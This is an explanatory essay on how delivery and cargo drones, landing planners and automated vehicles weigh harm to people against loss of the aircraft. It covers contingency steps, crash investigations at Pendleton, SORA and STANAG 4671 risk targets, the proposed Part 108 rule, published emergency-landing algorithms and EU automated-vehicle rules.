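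The best last resort also depends on where the drone works. Nagarajan, Dauer and Holzapfel (2026), in *Challenges and Opportunities in UAS Mission and Contingency Management*, describe a planned service carrying spare parts to a wind farm in the North Sea. If something goes wrong, the drone flies home or, as a last resort, deliberately crashes into the sea to spare the workers and turbines. They rule out a deliberate crash for a drone carrying relief supplies after a disaster, because nobody may know of a safe place to crash it and it may be needed for further deliveries.

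People still outrank property when a drone carries relief supplies. If losing the drone means that injured people go without medicine, the operator should count that as harm to people. This argument applies only where a replacement is hard to get, and it doesn't cover deliveries of ordinary consumer goods such as shampoo.

### Asimov's Third Law and its revision

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, rank self-protection last. A robot must protect itself unless this conflicts with obeying people or keeping them from harm. Applied to drones, the laws put people's safety first, the operator's orders second and the drone third, which is close to the argument for sacrificing a drone to protect people.

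In the story, the ordering of the laws fails. A robot called Speedy is so expensive that its makers have strengthened its Third Law, which covers self-protection. When its owners casually order it to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool, the order and the Third Law exactly balance, so it circles the pool. It stops circling only when a man puts his own life in danger in front of it. Asimov's laws therefore act as adjustable weights here, and a commercial decision to protect a costly machine has changed their balance.

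The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed a different set of laws in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). The first forbids people to deploy a robot unless the system of humans and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles. The third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as this allows a smooth transfer of control to others and is consistent with the first two laws.

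A drone that loses its radio link can protect itself by following a route agreed in advance towards better reception, which also gives its operator a chance to take over. If it instead keeps dodging obstacles and flying wherever it can, it may stay intact for a long time with nobody able to direct it. Asimov's Third Law would allow this until someone was in danger, but Murphy and Woods's version would not, because of its condition about control.

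Murphy and Woods have the better rule for drones, because people below are protected by control of the aircraft rather than its survival. But the rule still leaves a gap, since a smooth handover is of little use if the person who receives control can't do anything with it.

### The contingency ladder

Contingency management covers the rules and software that determine an aircraft's response to a failure. Nagarajan and colleagues say its aim is to minimise the risk to people on the ground and to other aircraft "while attempting to preserve the integrity of the aircraft". The responses typically escalate in steps.

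| Step | Trigger | What the operator loses | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | A fault that leaves full control, such as one failed sensor among several | Some backup | A second fault may leave no backup |
| Return | Lost radio link, bad weather ahead or a blocked delivery site | The delivery | Everyone along the route home |
| Divert | Too little power to get home, or a blocked route back | The delivery, and the cost of collecting the drone | Everyone on the way to the alternate site |
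| Land now | Fading power or control | Possibly the drone and cargo | People, cars and cables at an unprepared site |
| Parachute | No controlled flight, but enough height for the canopy to open | Usually some damage to the drone | Drift in the wind, and a slower impact |
| Cut power | A drone leaving its permitted area, or a parachute that fails | The drone and probably the cargo | A full-speed impact and possibly a fire |

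The steps are ordered roughly by how much they cost the operator, not by how much danger they pose to people. Returning costs little but may take a damaged drone over a town, while landing immediately in an empty field may destroy the drone but endanger nobody. A drone therefore shouldn't have to try each step in turn. The settings that let it skip to a more expensive step largely determine how much risk the operator passes on to the people below.

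Returning home is a popular default because the base is clear, familiar and staffed. It suits a lost radio link better than a damaged motor, because a drone that has lost its link may still fly normally. Diverting requires sites that the operator has already prepared. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a fictional mission in which a motorway accident brings rescue helicopters into the path of a cargo drone. The drone has to keep clear of the helicopters and the accident below. If it can't continue safely, it can turn back or use an alternate airport.

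Landing immediately means accepting a worse site. In *Emergency Landing Decision Method for Unmanned Aircraft*, Gomez and la Cour-Harbo (2021) give more weight to a site's distance, and less to confidence in its safety, as the emergency becomes more urgent. They reason that a drone that loses control on the way to a better site may come down somewhere it has never examined. Even a precautionary landing can go wrong, as when a Wing drone came to rest on power lines in Queensland.

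A parachute that slows the 10 kg drone to 5 metres per second reduces the impact energy from nearly 10,000 joules to 125. That can still injure someone. The less strict of the FAA's two injury limits for small drones flying over people corresponds to a 34-joule blow from a rigid object.

Using the parachute also means losing control over where the drone lands, because the motors normally have to stop before the canopy opens so that the propellers don't cut the lines. A descent from 100 metres at that speed takes 20 seconds, during which a wind of 8 metres per second carries the drone 160 metres. A drone whose parachute opens over a park might land on a dual carriageway. Near the ground, the canopy may not have time to open.

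Cutting a drone's power without a parachute makes sense mainly when staying in the air is worse, such as when the drone is flying towards a crowd or an airport and not responding to commands.

### Two accidents at Pendleton

Amazon's test flights at Pendleton, Oregon, show how a drone's emergency functions can fail. In June 2021 a motor stopped as a delivery drone switched from climbing to forward flight. The functions meant to stabilise and land the drone in such an emergency both failed, according to an FAA account that Bloomberg reported in 2022. The drone fell about 160 feet (49 metres) and burned, and the fire spread across some 25 acres of stubble.

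Nobody chose to sacrifice this aircraft, but deliberately cutting its power could have had the same result. A calculation that includes only harm to the person directly underneath would therefore omit part of the danger. Over dry farmland with few people nearby, fire may be the greater threat.

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at the same site within minutes of each other, in light rain. The NTSB found that faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had caused the software to register a landing and shut off the motors in midair. The drones fell 217 and 183 feet (66 and 56 metres). An earlier model had physical switches that detected contact with the ground. Bloomberg reported that the MK30 lacked them, but Amazon disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes.

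The software had carried out the most drastic step on the ladder as part of an ordinary landing routine. Any drone that can cut its own power can do so by mistake, and this matters more as fleets grow. If each of Amazon's nearly 6,000 daily flights lasts ten minutes, the fleet flies about 1,000 hours a day. At that rate, one mistaken shutdown per 10,000 flight hours would make a drone fall about every ten days.

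Requiring two independent signs of landing before the motors stop would make such mistakes rarer. The same precaution is harder to justify for emergency termination, because a drone that waits for confirmation from a second sensor may keep flying when it should come down. A designer can reasonably require more evidence for a routine shutdown than for an emergency one, even though both stop the motors.

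### How SORA and containment rank the aircraft

JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, publishes the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a widely used method for approving riskier drone flights. Version 2.5, from 2024, sets a target of no more than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground, with separate targets for collisions with other aircraft. Losing the drone doesn't count towards the ground target, so evidence that an operator's drones usually survive helps the operator only if their survival also protects people.

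The target of one death per million flight hours is hard to meet over a town. Gomez and la Cour-Harbo put the accident rate of uncrewed aircraft at about one per 1,000 flight hours. If a drone with a lethal area of 12.5 m² crashed at that rate over 4,000 people per square kilometre, and half of the people it hit died, it would kill 25 people per million flight hours. The operator would have to cut the risk 25-fold.

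The operator can use more reliable aircraft, fly over fewer people or fit a parachute. Under SORA, the operator can claim credit for a parachute by showing that it makes impacts less deadly and that an accidental opening wouldn't endanger the flight. If the parachute gave a tenfold reduction, the operator would still need a further 2.5-fold reduction from other measures.

However, a target per flight hour does not limit total harm. SORA doesn't govern Amazon's American flights, but a fleet that flew 1,000 hours a day and exactly met SORA's target would kill someone about every three years. If it grew tenfold, it could kill someone every few months and still meet the target.

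SORA's containment requirements give more detail on when to sacrifice a drone. The operator defines a space for normal flight and a margin around it, where a straying drone must turn back or land. Outside the margin is a "ground risk buffer". A drone that enters the buffer counts as out of control, and the emergency procedure, which may be flight termination, should bring it down before it reaches the area beyond. The requirements are stricter if that area includes a crowd or a town.

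Protecting people can mean destroying a drone that still flies normally but is heading the wrong way. The simplest rule makes the safety buffer on the ground as wide as the drone's altitude. If a drone at 120 metres descends by parachute at 5 metres per second, however, a wind of 8 metres per second would carry it about 190 metres, so the buffer would have to be wider than the 120 metres the rule gives.

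Rocket launches have long relied on sacrificing the vehicle to protect people. US launch rules in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations, list aborting the flight among the ways to protect people outside the launch area from a severe accident.

Containment depends on a working termination system. In July 2019 a 95 kg uncrewed prototype of a racing aircraft stopped responding to its pilot at Goodwood in southern England. The pilot pressed the kill switch, but it had no effect. According to Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, the aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace used by flights to Gatwick, until its battery ran out. It fell into a field about 40 metres from occupied houses.

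A flight termination switch needs its own radio link and circuit, because a switch that shares either with the controls may fail along with them. The American airline pilots' union ALPA raised a similar concern in comments summarised in the Federal Register (2024). It pointed to drones that had flown away after losing their radio link, and asked for specific requirements on ending a flight safely after a critical part fails.

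### Failure classes in STANAG 4671

NATO's STANAG 4671, an airworthiness standard for military fixed-wing drones of 150 kg to 20 tonnes, ranks people's lives above the aircraft in how it classifies failures. A failure is "catastrophic" if it could cause uncontrolled flight or an uncontrolled crash that might kill someone. It is "hazardous", one class lower, if the drone can still come down on a controlled path or make a forced landing and nobody is likely to die, even though the drone may be destroyed. A failure that leads to an emergency landing at a site chosen in advance, with no serious injury expected, is "major", the next class down.

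Drone designers have to keep catastrophic failures to about one per million flight hours, and hazardous failures may happen about ten times as often. A failure that destroys an airliner is normally catastrophic because the people aboard die, whereas a drone with no one aboard can be destroyed without killing anyone.

Classifying failures by severity gives manufacturers a reason to plan for sacrificing a drone. If an engine failure would otherwise send it into a village, a system that can reliably steer it into an empty valley reduces the failure from catastrophic to hazardous, even though the drone is lost either way.

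Civil certification in the United States uses a different standard. Under the FAA's (2022) airworthiness criteria for a delivery drone made by Wingcopter, the manufacturer has to complete reliability tests without "loss of control" or "loss of flight". Loss of control means that the drone departs from controlled flight. Loss of flight means that it can't complete the trip as planned, and it includes a parachute descent that ends outside the operator's recovery zone.

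That is a reasonable test of whether a drone is ready for service but would be a poor way to judge its operator afterwards. If a well-judged descent into an empty verge counted as heavily against the operator as an uncontrolled crash, the operator would have less reason to sacrifice the drone early.

### Part 108 and the person on watch

Most small commercial drones in the United States fly under Part 107 of the federal aviation rules. According to the FAA's *Safe and Secure Operations of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the pilot must ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people, other aircraft or property if control is lost for any reason. This requirement doesn't protect the drone itself or rank harm to people above damage to property.

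The FAA proposed Part 108, its rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, in August 2025. The final version has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and was still unpublished on 3 December, four days before its legal deadline, as Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). The details below come from the proposal and could change.

Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), so the ranking would not include occupants. But the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) including the load, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A parachute that makes a 10 kg drone fairly harmless would protect people much less from one that heavy.

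Operators would need adequate radio coverage, procedures for losing contact with the drone, and a way to identify and reduce hazards. They could not fly over large open-air gatherings such as concerts, and restrictions would tighten as population density rose, in five categories. These rules mostly limit who is underneath when a drone fails. The only response to a failure that the fact sheet mentions is the procedure for lost contact, which the operator would write.

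The reporting duties are stronger than those in the new UN rules for cars. Operators would have to tell the FAA about unplanned and precautionary landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. The FAA could therefore learn from a bad choice of landing place even when nobody was hurt.

The proposal would in some circumstances require the pilot of a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone, which seems to conflict with ranking people above machines. Ryan lists exceptions near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The reason for the rule is that a drone may be unable to detect such an aircraft. But it would shift part of the duty to avoid a collision from the drone's operator to the pilot, the only person who could die in the air. The FAA reopened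 comments in January 2026 on right of way and on devices that make aircraft visible to each other.

Part 108 would also change who can intervene in an emergency. A "flight coordinator" would oversee the drones and step in if necessary, but would not fly them by hand. According to DLA Piper (2025), coordinators would give high-level commands through automated systems, and industry groups object to losing manual control. Nilsson notes in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) that no coordinator may have more drones than one person can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal flight.

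The objection is understandable, but a person watching a dozen drones is unlikely to take over a tumbling one in time to steer it. Coordinators could more usefully choose between steps on the ladder, for example by ordering a drone to land in a field they know is empty instead of flying home across the town. This would meet Murphy and Woods's condition only if the drone's software offered the choice early enough and the limit on drones per coordinator allowed for several failing at once. A storm or a faulty software update could affect all of a coordinator's drones.

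## How a failing aircraft chooses where to come down

Landing planners, the programs that choose where a failing aircraft comes down, first determine the area it can still reach, because an empty field is no help if the aircraft cannot get there. They then search that area for landing sites and estimate the danger at each site and on the way to it.

*Evaluating Risk to People and Property for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning* (Di Donato and Atkins, 2017) sets out a procedure of this kind for light aircraft and small drones. The aircraft first checks the ground nearby with its own sensors and lands there if it looks safe. Otherwise it picks a site from a stored database, flies to it and checks again on arrival. It has to commit to a site before it runs out of energy, because a long search for a better one can end in a crash.

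### What the aircraft can still reach

A fixed-wing drone that loses its engine becomes a glider. Its range in still air is its height multiplied by its glide ratio, the distance it moves forward for each metre it sinks. From 120 metres, a drone with a glide ratio of 10 can travel about 1.2 km, which puts roughly 4.5 square kilometres within reach. At 20 metres per second, the glide lasts about a minute.

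Wind changes this range. If the same drone glides into a headwind of 8 metres per second, it covers only about 720 metres, while a tailwind of that strength carries it about 1,680 metres. Turning also costs height. Tekaslan and Atkins (2025), in *Gradient-Guided Search for Autonomous Contingency Landing Planning*, estimate the shortest path to a landing place as

shortest path = straight-line distance + R × α

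where R is the aircraft's turning radius and α is the angle it must turn through, in radians. For a drone with a turning radius of 60 metres, a site 1.1 km directly behind it is nearly 1.3 km away by this estimate. The site is out of reach even though it lies inside the 1.2 km circle.

A planner that uses the full range of glide angles leaves no margin for error. In the shallowest possible glide, a gust can make the aircraft stall, while the steepest glide brings it in fast. Tekaslan and Atkins aim for an angle halfway between the two. This rules out some distant sites but makes the aircraft more likely to reach the remaining ones.

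A multirotor that loses all thrust cannot control where it comes down. If we ignore air resistance, one that fails at 120 metres while flying at 15 metres per second hits the ground about five seconds later and 75 metres further on.

Planning software can help a multirotor choose where to land if it still has some thrust. *Comprehensive Risk-based Planning for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Rooftop Landing*, by Castagno, Ochoa and Atkins, describes a planner designed for problems such as a low battery, bad weather or a lost radio link, in which the drone can still make a stable approach. In tests, the planner considered sites within 200 metres.

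Some larger drones take off on rotors and cruise on a wing. Tekaslan and Atkins keep these drones in winged flight after a failure, because gliding uses no fuel and works whichever motor has stopped. The drone can fly farther this way, but it needs a runway to land.

### Building a list of sites

A drone's camera can't show what is behind the drone or hidden by a building, so most planners also store a list of landing sites. Di Donato and Atkins compile theirs from OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers edit. They start with open areas such as car parks, grass, sports grounds, farmland and water. They remove everything within 10 metres of a mapped hazard, such as a building, road, railway, power line or tree. They then trim 30 metres from the edges of what is left, so every remaining site has room for a circle at least 30 metres in radius.

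In their test city, Milan, this produced many sites on the outskirts and few in the centre. Castagno and colleagues add rooftops to fill such gaps. In a 2.5 km² area of Witten, Germany, they found 3,492 possible sites, about 70% of them on buildings. They prefer flat roofs, which are often empty and may be safer for people than a street or pavement. Their data show a roof's shape but not its use, so a flat roof with a café would look as suitable as a bare one.

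Old map data can make a dangerous landing site look safe. In Di Donato and Atkins's model, "greenfield" and "brownfield" land has a low risk to people, property and the aircraft at any hour. OpenStreetMap uses these labels for land that is due to become a construction site. If construction has started since someone last edited the map, some of the best-scoring sites in the city will have workers and cranes on them.

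### Scoring a site

Di Donato and Atkins give each site a score, with lower scores being better:

R = W₁ × people + W₂ × property + W₃ × vehicle + W₄ × area

The first three terms are the risks to people on the ground, to property and to the aircraft. Each is 0 for low risk, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high, depending on the type of site and the time of day. The fourth term, area, runs from 0 for the largest sites to 1 for the smallest. In the case study, all four weights are 0.25. The scores below leave out the area term.

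| Site during business hours | People | Property | Vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brownfield land | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Farmland | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Grass | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Lake or river | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sports ground | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Car park | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

Landing in the lake would probably destroy the drone but hurt nobody, while the sports ground is likely to have people on it. The two sites have the same score because equal weights make a high risk to the drone count as much as a high risk to people. The choice then depends on the area term. If the sports ground is one size class larger than the lake, its total is 0.0625 lower, so the planner sends the drone there.

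Di Donato and Atkins chose these levels to illustrate the method and say that setting acceptable levels would require careful discussion with the people affected. The weights need the same discussion. With a weight of 0.7 for people and 0.1 for each of the other terms, a medium risk to people would add 0.35 to the score. The worst possible results for property, vehicle and area would together add only 0.3, so the planner would always choose the lake over the sports ground.

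### Estimating who is there

The term for people can be no more accurate than the estimate of how many are present. Most planners use census data, which record where people live, so an office district that looks almost empty in the data may be packed at noon. Di Donato and Atkins (2016), in *Exploring Non-Aviation Information Sources for Aircraft Emergency Landing Planning*, give the example of a football stadium that is unused for much of the year but may hold over 100,000 people during a game.

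Their answer was to combine the census with mobile-phone records. They used calls and text messages in Milan from November and December 2013, which Telecom Italia had released as totals for 10,000 squares, each 235 metres across, in ten-minute intervals. For each square, they estimate the share of the city's people who are there as

share = (1 − r) × census share + r × phone share

where r is the city's phone activity at that moment divided by its usual daily peak, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose an office district has 0.1% of the city's residents and 1% of its phone activity. At a busy midday r is 1, and the model puts 1% of the city's people there. At a quiet hour when r is 0.2, the same phone share gives an estimate of 0.28%. The census counts for more at night because people who are asleep don't make calls.

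The shares always add up to 1, so a planner can use the model to see which parts of Milan are busiest, but not whether commuters have increased the total number of people in the city. This is enough to compare two sites but not to decide whether either is safe.

Phone activity can also be low where a crowd is large. When Inter played AC Milan at the San Siro stadium on 22 December 2013, phone activity there rose before the match, at half-time and after the final whistle. During play, the stadium barely stood out on the map despite its huge crowd. A drone relying on that map could have treated the stadium as fairly empty if it had failed in the middle of the first half.

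Di Donato and Atkins suggest loading the dates of planned events before the flight and using records of all phones present, including those not in use. They also propose an alarm that raises a square's rating for risk to people by one level when its activity is more than twice the normal level. The alarm flagged squares near the stadium on another match night. But because the scale has only three levels, a crowd of 50,000 can't be rated a higher risk than a busy five-a-side pitch.

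Even good phone data are updated slowly relative to an aircraft's speed. Di Donato and Atkins calculate that a small drone flying at 50 mph (80 km/h) would cross about 57 squares in the ten minutes between updates. They conclude that phone data are probably good enough for choosing a route, but that the aircraft still needs its own sensors for the landing.

### Why the route can matter more than the site

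Suppose a damaged drone can head for either of two sites. Site A is a clear car park beyond some housing. Landing there would cause an expected 0.0001 casualties, but the drone has a 5% chance of falling short among the houses, which would cause an expected 0.02. Site B is nearby scrub that would wreck the drone. Landing there would cause an expected 0.0003 casualties, since bushes might hide a walker. The drone has a 1% chance of falling short of Site B, which would cause an expected 0.001.

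Multiplying the casualties in each outcome by its probability gives the expected harm of each choice:

| | Site A: car park | Site B: scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Drone arrives | 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 | 0.99 × 0.0003 = 0.000297 |
| Drone falls short | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 |
| Total | about 0.0011 | about 0.0003 |

The car park is the safer place to land, and landing there would save the drone, but a planner that compared only the landing sites would choose wrongly. Flying to the car park is more than three times as dangerous for people, because over 90% of the risk comes from the flight over the houses.

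The result depends heavily on the 5% chance of falling short. Site A becomes safer for people only if that chance is below about 1%. A better estimate of how far the drone can still fly is therefore more useful than an exact count of people in the car park.

Suppose the planner adds a penalty for losing the drone. The drone is always lost at site B, but at site A it is lost only if it falls short. The planner switches to site A once the penalty exceeds about 0.0008 casualties, or one casualty per 1,200 lost drones. As with the $50,000 drone flown home over a town, even a small penalty for losing the aircraft can outweigh the danger to people, because the loss is certain.

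### Trading the site against the route

Di Donato and Atkins include the route by charging the aircraft for each square it crosses:

cost of a step = w × (average share of people in the two squares + a fixed charge for distance)

A diagonal step adds more to the total, in proportion to its length. Landing adds the site's score, and a standard search method called A* finds the route and site with the lowest total. The formula doesn't include the probability of falling short, so the weight w has to substitute for it. A high w favours the nearest site, which suits an aircraft running out of energy. If the aircraft can keep flying but will be difficult to land, as with a broken wing flap, a low w is more suitable because it favours the best site.

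With w set to 50, the planner planned a landing from the same point in central Milan at two times on Friday 8 November 2013. At 6 a.m. it sent the drone across the quiet centre to a large brownfield site. By 9 a.m. the centre had filled up, and it sent the drone south to a farm field instead. Farmland scores worse than brownfield land only on risk to the aircraft, so the second plan put the drone in more danger in order to fly over fewer people. This happened even though the site criteria had equal weights, because the planner's penalty for the route counts people and distance but not damage to the drone.

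Castagno and colleagues make the trade-off more explicit:

total risk = 0.6 × site risk + 0.4 × path risk

site risk = 0.5 × terrain + 0.25 × population + 0.25 × property

The terrain term covers the risk to the drone from the type and size of the landing surface. Multiplying the weights gives terrain 30% of the total and harm to people at the site only 15%. The path risk is the distance flown, with a penalty for passing within 10 metres of an obstacle. It doesn't include the people underneath, so flying 150 metres over a crowded square adds the same path risk as flying 150 metres over a river. In the two-site example, it would reflect the greater distance to the car park but not the houses in between.

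Short flights usually expose fewer people, so the distance term gives people some indirect protection. But the population term barely distinguishes between crowded places. It reaches 0.5 at an average density of one person per 100 square metres and can never exceed 1. A place with five times the average density scores about 0.97, so a packed market square can score only slightly higher.

Planning a path to every site would take too long, so the planner ranks the sites using straight-line distances and then works out full paths to the best four. In simulations from six chosen positions and 100 random ones over Witten, this shortcut found the lowest-risk option every time. Identifying the sites took less than 30 milliseconds on average, and planning the paths took about 300. However, the simulations used the planner's own formula to decide which option was best, so they didn't test whether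 the weights protect people.

### Gliding to a runway

Tekaslan and Atkins studied a large cargo drone that has lost all thrust, using a four-seat Cessna 182 as a stand-in. Their planner builds a path from short segments, turning by up to 30 degrees at each step. It scores each possible step on how well it fits a steady descent, the distance left, the direction of approach and the population below. Population has a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, and the terms that guide the aircraft to the runway share the rest. The search requires a path that reaches the runway safely, so the population below can affect the route but not the destination.

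Researchers simulated 108 emergencies over Long Island, New York, from nine positions, three heights and four headings, all ending at the same runway at Republic Airport. For comparison, they used Dubins paths, which are simple routes made of turns and straight lines, and picked the one that exposed people below the least.

| Starting height | Mean population risk, new planner | Mean population risk, Dubins path | Reduction |
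|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 ft (1,200 m) | 0.041 | 0.059 | 31% |
| 6,000 ft (1,800 m) | 0.016 | 0.049 | 67% |
| 10,000 ft (3,000 m) | 0.025 | 0.028 | 9% |

The planner found a path within one second in 75 cases and within three seconds in 104. In the other four, the aircraft would have used the Dubins path, which takes a fraction of a second to calculate. This is a good arrangement because the aircraft always has a path to follow. However, from 4,000 feet, the planner's worst path was slightly riskier than the worst Dubins path, which can't be seen from the averages.

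The weighting of the population term also favours the landing over the people near it. The term ignores population above 5,000 feet and gives it more weight as the aircraft descends, which makes sense. But it also reduces the weight as the aircraft nears the runway, on the grounds that the aircraft is supposed to land there. In a descent that starts below 5,000 feet, the combined weight is roughly proportional to x(1 − x)², where x is the fraction of the path already flown, so it peaks a third of the way along. With a tenth of the path left, the weight is about 6% of its peak, although a gliding aircraft whose height is misjudged is most likely to come down just short of the runway.

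Tekaslan and Atkins also identified unusually high densities in the census data as outliers and lowered them to the third-quartile value, the level that three quarters of areas don't exceed. This was meant to make the estimate more representative. It removes errors, but it would also count a real cluster of tower blocks as no more crowded than an ordinary dense neighbourhood.

People in other aircraft are bystanders too. Di Donato and Atkins left them out because air traffic controllers give priority to an aircraft in distress. Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) made them a central concern in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, which describes a planner for Washington, D.C. Tekaslan and Atkins mapped busy airspace using flights recorded on 29 January 2025, the day an airliner and a helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, and added helicopter routes and no-fly zones.

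This planner first chooses among six airports. It gives the largest weight, 0.5, to how easily the aircraft can reach the airport, and smaller weights to a headwind, a large runway, and the absence of commercial or military traffic. None of the terms measures how many people live under the approach.

The planner then looks for a route. It adds up exposure to air traffic along the whole path but counts population only as one of several terms that guide the next step. The traffic total is usually so much larger that population affects the route only where the traffic risk is negligible. In effect, the planner ranks people in the air above people on the ground. This ranking comes from how the formula combines its terms and can't be seen from the weights alone.

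The results reflect this order. Tekaslan and Atkins simulated 1,000 engine failures with both risks included. The new planner and the Dubins method both found a path in 963 of them. The new planner had clearly less exposure to air traffic in 645 cases and more in 78. It did better for people on the ground in 559 cases and worse in 367. In one case it reduced exposure to traffic by about five seconds but raised exposure on the ground from 27.6 seconds to 148. These seconds are weighted, so a second in the busiest airspace or over the most crowded ground counts in full and a second elsewhere counts for less.

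This formula seems to give too little weight to the people below. It puts air traffic first, which has some justification because a collision with an airliner could kill far more people than a light aircraft crashing into a street. But the formula counts only seconds of exposure. To justify the order, the planner would also need the chance of a collision in each second and the number of people likely to die in it. Controllers can also move other aircraft out of the way, whereas nobody can clear a suburb in a few minutes.

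Including them properly takes time. The planner needed 2.9 seconds on average when it considered only air traffic and 9 seconds when it also considered the ground. When it found no path to the first airport and had to try others, the average rose to about 30 seconds. The small drone gliding from 120 metres sinks 2 metres per second, so it would lose 18 metres of height and 180 metres of range during a 9-second wait. A 30-second wait would use up half its flight. A small drone has a much smaller area to search, as the fast results from Witten show, but it still has to choose between planning quickly and planning carefully.

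Tekaslan and Atkins suggest working out the slower plans before takeoff and storing them for emergencies. The aircraft can then respond almost at once, but its estimate of traffic and crowds may be hours old.

### Checking the ground on arrival

Stored data can't show whether someone is walking across the landing site right now. NASA's Safe2Ditch, an earlier system for small drones, was built around this problem. Its stated priorities are to avoid people, then property, then damage to the drone. It picks a site from a database using a score that gives the most weight to how likely the site is to be empty. As it descends, the drone uses a camera to detect movement and diverts if something enters the site. Below a certain height, it no longer has the energy to reach another site and must land at the one it has chosen.

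In 2,000 simulated landings with up to ten moving targets, the drone came down on an occupied site less than 1% of the time. That figure excludes targets that were on the site but outside the camera's view, on the assumption that nobody would knowingly walk under a landing drone. However, a child or someone wearing headphones might walk under one without realizing the danger.

NASA and its partners also made 16 test flights, at heights of 30 to 120 metres. In seven, nothing moved near the site, and the drone always landed at its first choice. In eight, a remote-controlled car or a person in protective clothing moved around the site, and the system generally detected the movement within about three seconds. In the remaining flight, something moved just outside the site and the drone diverted needlessly. The system's estimates of position were often wrong by 5 to 10 metres, a serious error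 when the sites were only 4 or 9 metres in radius. Because the system works by detecting movement, it could also miss a person lying still on the grass.

Software that recognises objects can deal with people who keep still. de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments*, use a neural network to label every pixel from a downward-facing camera. Each label has a risk value, such as 0 for grass, 1 for other vegetation and 4 for vehicles and pedestrians. The software widens the dangerous areas to add a safety margin and then picks the point with the lowest value of

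V = α × risk + β × distance

where α and β are weights. A larger β makes the drone accept a riskier place because it is closer. The priority given to people lies partly in these weights and partly in the risk values. Since vehicles and pedestrians both have a value of 4, the software has no reason to prefer hitting an empty parked car to hitting a person.

The system's most useful feature is that it keeps the highest risk value recorded for each spot on the ground since the emergency began. If a pedestrian steps off a path or the network briefly fails to recognise her, the path stays marked as dangerous. This doesn't help if the network classifies her as grass in every image. False alarms also stay on the map, so a shadow once misclassified as a person can send the drone towards a site farther away.

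De la Torre-Vanegas and colleagues report that over 90% of landings succeeded in tests with a simulated drone moving through real aerial footage of cities. The footage provides realistic streets and lighting without endangering anyone, but the people in it can't react to the drone. If the success rate was only slightly above 90%, nearly one landing in ten failed. That is too many for routine flights over crowds, but it may be far better than landing blindly.

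A fixed list of labels can't capture everything that matters about a place. An empty school playing field looks like grass, even if break time starts in one minute. A language model that can interpret images might recognise the school and infer the danger, though it might also describe a field as empty when it isn't. If it took five seconds to answer, the gliding drone would have lost 10 metres of height, and a multirotor without thrust would already be on the ground. Such a model could be more useful before takeoff, when it would have time to check aerial photographs of the route and flag playing fields, roof terraces and new building sites. An operator could check its suggestions before adding them to the database, and faster software could still watch for people during the descent.

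## What laws say about lives inside and outside the vehicle

Engineers choose most of the weights in planning software, but European law forbids fully automated cars from putting the people inside ahead of the people outside. Most other lawmakers have not set an order. Aviation and spaceflight have their own rules, which often protect people on the ground first.

### The four European clauses

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles has four provisions, all in its second annex, about whose safety the software should protect.

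| Point | Duty | Part of the annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.2(d) | Give the highest priority to protecting human life | Normal traffic |
| 2.1.1.1 | Don't weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to life is unavoidable | Critical traffic situations |
| 2.1.1.2 | Don't subordinate lives outside the vehicle to lives inside it | Critical traffic situations |
| 2.1.2 | Take the vulnerability of road users into account | Critical traffic situations |

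Point 1.1.2(d) ranks human life above the car and its cargo, but it covers only life, so it would not clearly forbid a van from risking injury to a cyclist's wrist to save its load. A separate duty to minimise safety risks to occupants and other road users would count against doing so, although that duty doesn't mention property.

Under point 2.1.1.2, the lives of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated to" the lives of those inside. A manufacturer therefore may not put occupants first, but it may count everyone equally or put bystanders first.

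The taxi with weakening brakes shows the difference if the chance of killing a pedestrian at the crossing on the way to the lay-by is 0.8% instead of 0.5%. Stopping in the lane still has an expected harm of 0.004 for the two passengers and 0.002 for the driver behind.

| Rule | Comparison (stop against roll on) | Choice | Allowed under 2.1.1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants first | 0.004 against 0 | Roll on | No |
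| Occupants count double | 0.010 against 0.008 | Roll on | Probably not |
| Everyone counts equally | 0.006 against 0.008 | Stop | Yes |
| Bystanders first | 0.002 against 0.008 | Stop | Yes |

The second row is arguable. A manufacturer's lawyer could say that "subordinated" means ranked below, and that a bystander whose life has half the weight of an occupant's still counts. The lawyer might add that I-beams and crumple zones already favour occupants in every car on sale. But a large enough weight on occupants gives the same result as ranking them first, so a clause that allowed unequal weights would forbid almost nothing.

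At the original 0.5% risk, the taxi would go to the lay-by under any of the first three rules. A single stop therefore can't show which rule a car follows, and manufacturers have no official guidance on how to prove it.

A manufacturer that put bystanders first couldn't ignore its passengers altogether, because the duty to minimise safety risks covers occupants as well as other road users. It could still give bystanders priority by considering passengers' safety only when choosing between options that were equally safe for everyone else.

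Point 2.1.1.2 also matters because the regulation's general safety test could miss a shift of risk from one group to another. Under that test, a risk is unreasonable if the "overall level of risk" to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle. A car that made its passengers much safer and pedestrians slightly less safe might pass.

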